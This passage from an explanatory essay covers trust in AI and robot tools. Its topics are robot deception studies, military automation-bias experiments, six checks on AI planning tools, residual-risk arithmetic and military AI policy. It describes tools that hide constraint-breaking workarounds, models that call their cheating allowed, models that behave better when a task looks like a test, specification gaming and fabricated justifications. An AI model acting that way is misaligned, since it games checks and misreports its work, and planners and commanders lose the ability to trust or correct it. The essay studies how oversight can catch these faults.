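The evidence on machines is thinner. *Lying About Lying*, a 2023 paper by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard, describes experiments with a deceptive robot assistant in a driving simulation. Participants, 341 online and 20 in a laboratory, had to rush a friend to hospital. The assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned there had been no police.

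The assistant then gave one of several responses, ranging from no apology to an apology that admitted the deception and explained it. None fully restored trust, but a simple "I am sorry" that didn't admit deceit worked best. The researchers suggested that people don't expect robots to deceive them, so they mistook the false warning for a fault. In Kim and colleagues' terms, people who heard only "I am sorry" could treat a breach of integrity as a lapse in ability.

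*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports a similar split in an experiment with a small humanoid robot. After the robot violated participants' trust, their moral trust in it fell significantly. Their trust in its performance also fell, but the change was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Because technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants and the result was so close to the threshold, the experiment can't show that trust in the robot's performance was unharmed.

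Whether an apology repairs trust depends partly on its timing. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had 319 people take part in a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that made a mistake. Apologies and promises could repair trust if the robot offered them when it next asked to be trusted, but not if it offered them straight after the mistake. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored trust after a robot had broken it repeatedly. Studies reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also found that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise.

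Checking a tool's plans gives a planner better evidence than an apology does. Suppose a tool used to hide a workaround in 10 percent of its plans, and the supplier says it has fixed the fault. If nothing had changed, the chance of 29 clean plans in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5 percent. A planner who checks 29 plans thoroughly and finds nothing has fairly good evidence that the rate has fallen. If she catches only 70 percent of hidden workarounds, she needs 42 clean plans for the same assurance.

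### Experiments with military users

Many legal scholars have warned that officers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested this in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a decision-support tool that the military uses to select targets (abstract quoted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026).

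The participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that more detailed information eliminated this difference and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

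A lower approval rate is evidence that officers were reluctant, but they may have been wrong to hold back. We also can't tell from the reported results whether officers would notice an undisclosed rule violation in a recommendation. The finding about detail is encouraging only if the detail is true. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. An agent that invents earnings figures could just as easily invent the supporting detail for a plan.

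Kahn and colleagues looked more directly at whether people follow bad advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

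| Easier rounds with advice from an algorithm | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row is a share of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed that advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

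The second row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But about 524 easier rounds should have included an algorithm's advice, since 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and four of the nine experimental conditions provided such advice. The paper's table includes 516 rounds, nearly all of them, so it seems to include those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having "rejected" correct advice, and the 44 percent would greatly overstate aversion.

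Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent), while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in general, but it couldn't help in this experiment because the adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right.

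Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, but the comparison can't establish it, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were also much better at the task in practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test errors of omission. A planner faces this kind of error when a summary leaves out a constraint, and has no reference picture to compare the summary with.

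People may also behave differently when the danger feels real. Georgia Tech Research Institute researchers found that participants in a realistic mock emergency followed a robot guide despite its earlier mistakes, whereas people in simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. But realism doesn't always increase reliance. The Australian Army Research Centre described experiments that realistically simulated decisions about lethal force, and the results suggested that people may sometimes ignore an AI tool's data entirely.

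These findings make it hard to predict whether a given planner will rely on a tool too much or too little. A human reviewer won't necessarily approve every plan, but scepticism doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find a hidden workaround, since a sceptic who rejects plans at random will do no better than chance.

### Six checks

Suppose a relief organisation asks a tool for the cheapest plan to deliver vaccines to 12 clinics by Friday, using refrigerated trucks and keeping every driver under eight hours a day. The planner could check the result in six ways.

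| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Have separate software verify every hard constraint | A driver scheduled for ten hours | A limit nobody wrote down, or a wrong travel time that both programs use |
| Compare the formal problem with the request | An eight-hour limit that has become a penalty | Something the request also left out, such as a clinic that closes on Wednesdays |
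| Ask which constraints the plan relaxes | A breach that the tool has recorded | A breach that the tool doesn't recognise or doesn't admit |
| Inspect the logs and sources | A travel time that a model made up | The wrong objective, pursued with accurate data |
| Test the tool on a case with a known answer | A fault that affects most plans | A fault that appears only in unusual conditions |
| Keep drafting apart from acting | An unapproved action, such as cancelling another charity's truck booking | A workaround inside a plan that someone approves |

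The first check takes little effort because verifying a plan is much easier than finding one. A short program can add up each driver's hours and compare the total with the eight-hour limit. Somebody should write that program from the original request, because a program based on the tool's formal version would repeat any mistakes in it. If the tool counts only driving time and the legal limit includes loading, a checker that also counts only driving time could approve a plan in which a driver works ten hours.

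For the second check, a planner who can't read formulas can test a deliberately bad plan. She could give the formal version a schedule in which one driver works 14 hours. If the software accepts it without a penalty, the limit on hours is missing, and if it accepts it with a penalty, the limit is soft. This test works even in a quiet week, when the best plan would be the same with or without the limit.

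To check for relaxed constraints, planners can ask for a list of every constraint, with whether it is hard or soft, the largest breach, and the cost of a plan with no breaches. This is better than asking "Does the plan follow the rules?", which is likely to get a yes. Where possible, the optimiser should produce the list. A language model's own account is weaker evidence, since the models in AISI's tests often described their cheating as allowed.

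Inspecting sources takes longer, so planners usually have to sample. If a plan uses 300 figures and a model invented six of them, checking 20 at random has a 34 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking 100 raises the chance to 91 percent. Planners can use their time more efficiently by starting with the figures that would change the plan if they were wrong, such as the travel time on the longest route.

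Planners can test a tool on a past week that experienced staff planned by hand. They can also give it a problem with no lawful solution, such as 12 clinics and one truck. The tool should report that no plan exists, and if it returns a schedule instead, it has dropped a constraint. Planners should repeat these tests after every update and make them look like ordinary work, because some models behave better when a task looks like a test.

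The sixth check is a precaution. Planners can let the tool read bookings but not change them, so that it can't cancel anyone's truck. This doesn't protect the bookings if another program carries out every plan as soon as a hurried manager clicks "approve".

### What is left after checking

No published study gives the share of plans that hide a workaround or the share that a review would catch, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 plans hide a workaround and a review catches 70 of those without rejecting any sound plans. The planner accepts 930 plans, of which 30 still hide one, or 3.2 percent. More generally, if h is the share of plans that hide a workaround and c is the share of those that the check catches, the share left among accepted plans is

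h(1 − c) / (1 − hc).

| Check | Workarounds caught | Plans accepted | Accepted plans that hide one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Asking the tool | 40 | 960 | 6.3% |
| Review | 70 | 930 | 3.2% |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 82 | 918 | 2.0% |
| Both, if asking finds nothing new | 70 | 930 | 3.2% |

The last two rows show why a second check should work differently from the first. Asking the tool helps a good deal if it sometimes reveals breaches that the reviewer would overlook, but if it reveals only the obvious ones, it takes time without making the planner any safer. Adding a second reviewer has the same problem if both reviewers read the same misleading summary.

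Real reviewers also reject some sound plans. If they reject 5 percent of the 900 sound plans, the planner loses 45 of them. The share of accepted plans with a hidden workaround rises from 3.2 to 3.4 percent, because fewer sound plans are accepted.

### When checking costs too much

If a full review takes an hour, reviewing 100 of these plans takes 100 hours and catches seven workarounds, or about 14 hours per workaround. That much time is worth spending to keep a clinic from going without vaccine, but not to keep a driver from getting home 20 minutes late.

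Time is scarcer in war. Shereshevsky illustrates how AI changes the pace by comparing a hypothetical human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. One officer working an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each target. He considers this growth in scale a more serious danger than automation bias, because it could lead to far more destruction even if every target were lawful. His argument is theoretical, and the experiments did not test it.

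Too much checking can also drive people away from a tool that does better than they would. Suppose planners working by hand unknowingly break a limit in 8 percent of their plans. On the invented figures, the unchecked tool does worse, at 10 percent, but with either check it does better. A manager who found one hidden workaround and went back to planning by hand would end up with more broken limits than if she had kept the tool and reviewed its plans.

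It makes sense to run automatic checks on every plan, because they take almost no effort to run once written. People can then review the plans that would do serious or irreversible harm if they went wrong, and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, nobody would notice if an apparently routine kind of plan had started to go wrong.

### CSET's advice to commanders

In April 2025 CSET proposed five measures for military commanders who use AI decision-support tools:

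- Set the time, place and conditions in which a unit may use the tool, according to the risk.
- Train operators in what the tool can and can't do, with formal qualifications for those involved in lethal operations.
- Certify units regularly and share performance data with the people who test the system.
- Appoint a "Responsible AI Officer" in the unit to spread knowledge and report incidents.
- Document the system's faults and its users' mistakes.

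These measures mostly concern how an organisation is run, and none of them would reveal that a particular plan had exceeded a limit. But they make the six checks more likely to happen. Regular certification is an obvious occasion for tests with known answers, and a unit that sets conditions for use can forbid the tool from acting on its own drafts. The West Point results offer some support for training, although one of the three researchers works there and the study could not isolate the effect of training.

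Use of such tools has since grown faster than the rules for them. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran, getting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before 2026, they write, an Army unit using Maven had matched, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That reduction leaves far fewer people who might notice something odd.

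The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support tools, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They attribute the gap to a flawed assumption that such tools preserve human judgement because a person makes the final decision. In a defence law for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

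Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to go further than CSET advises. It would make a named person accountable for each engagement and require records of the tool's reasoning. Those records would help with inspections, although a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of specification gaming, such as a tool that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. The behaviour they describe comes from experiments, and they report no cases from military operations.

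Regular certification requires an independent tester. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, who broadly agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. A unit can still start on CSET's last measure by itself. If it records how many plans it checked, how many contained a hidden workaround and which check found each one, it can replace the invented 10 and 70 percent with its own estimates.
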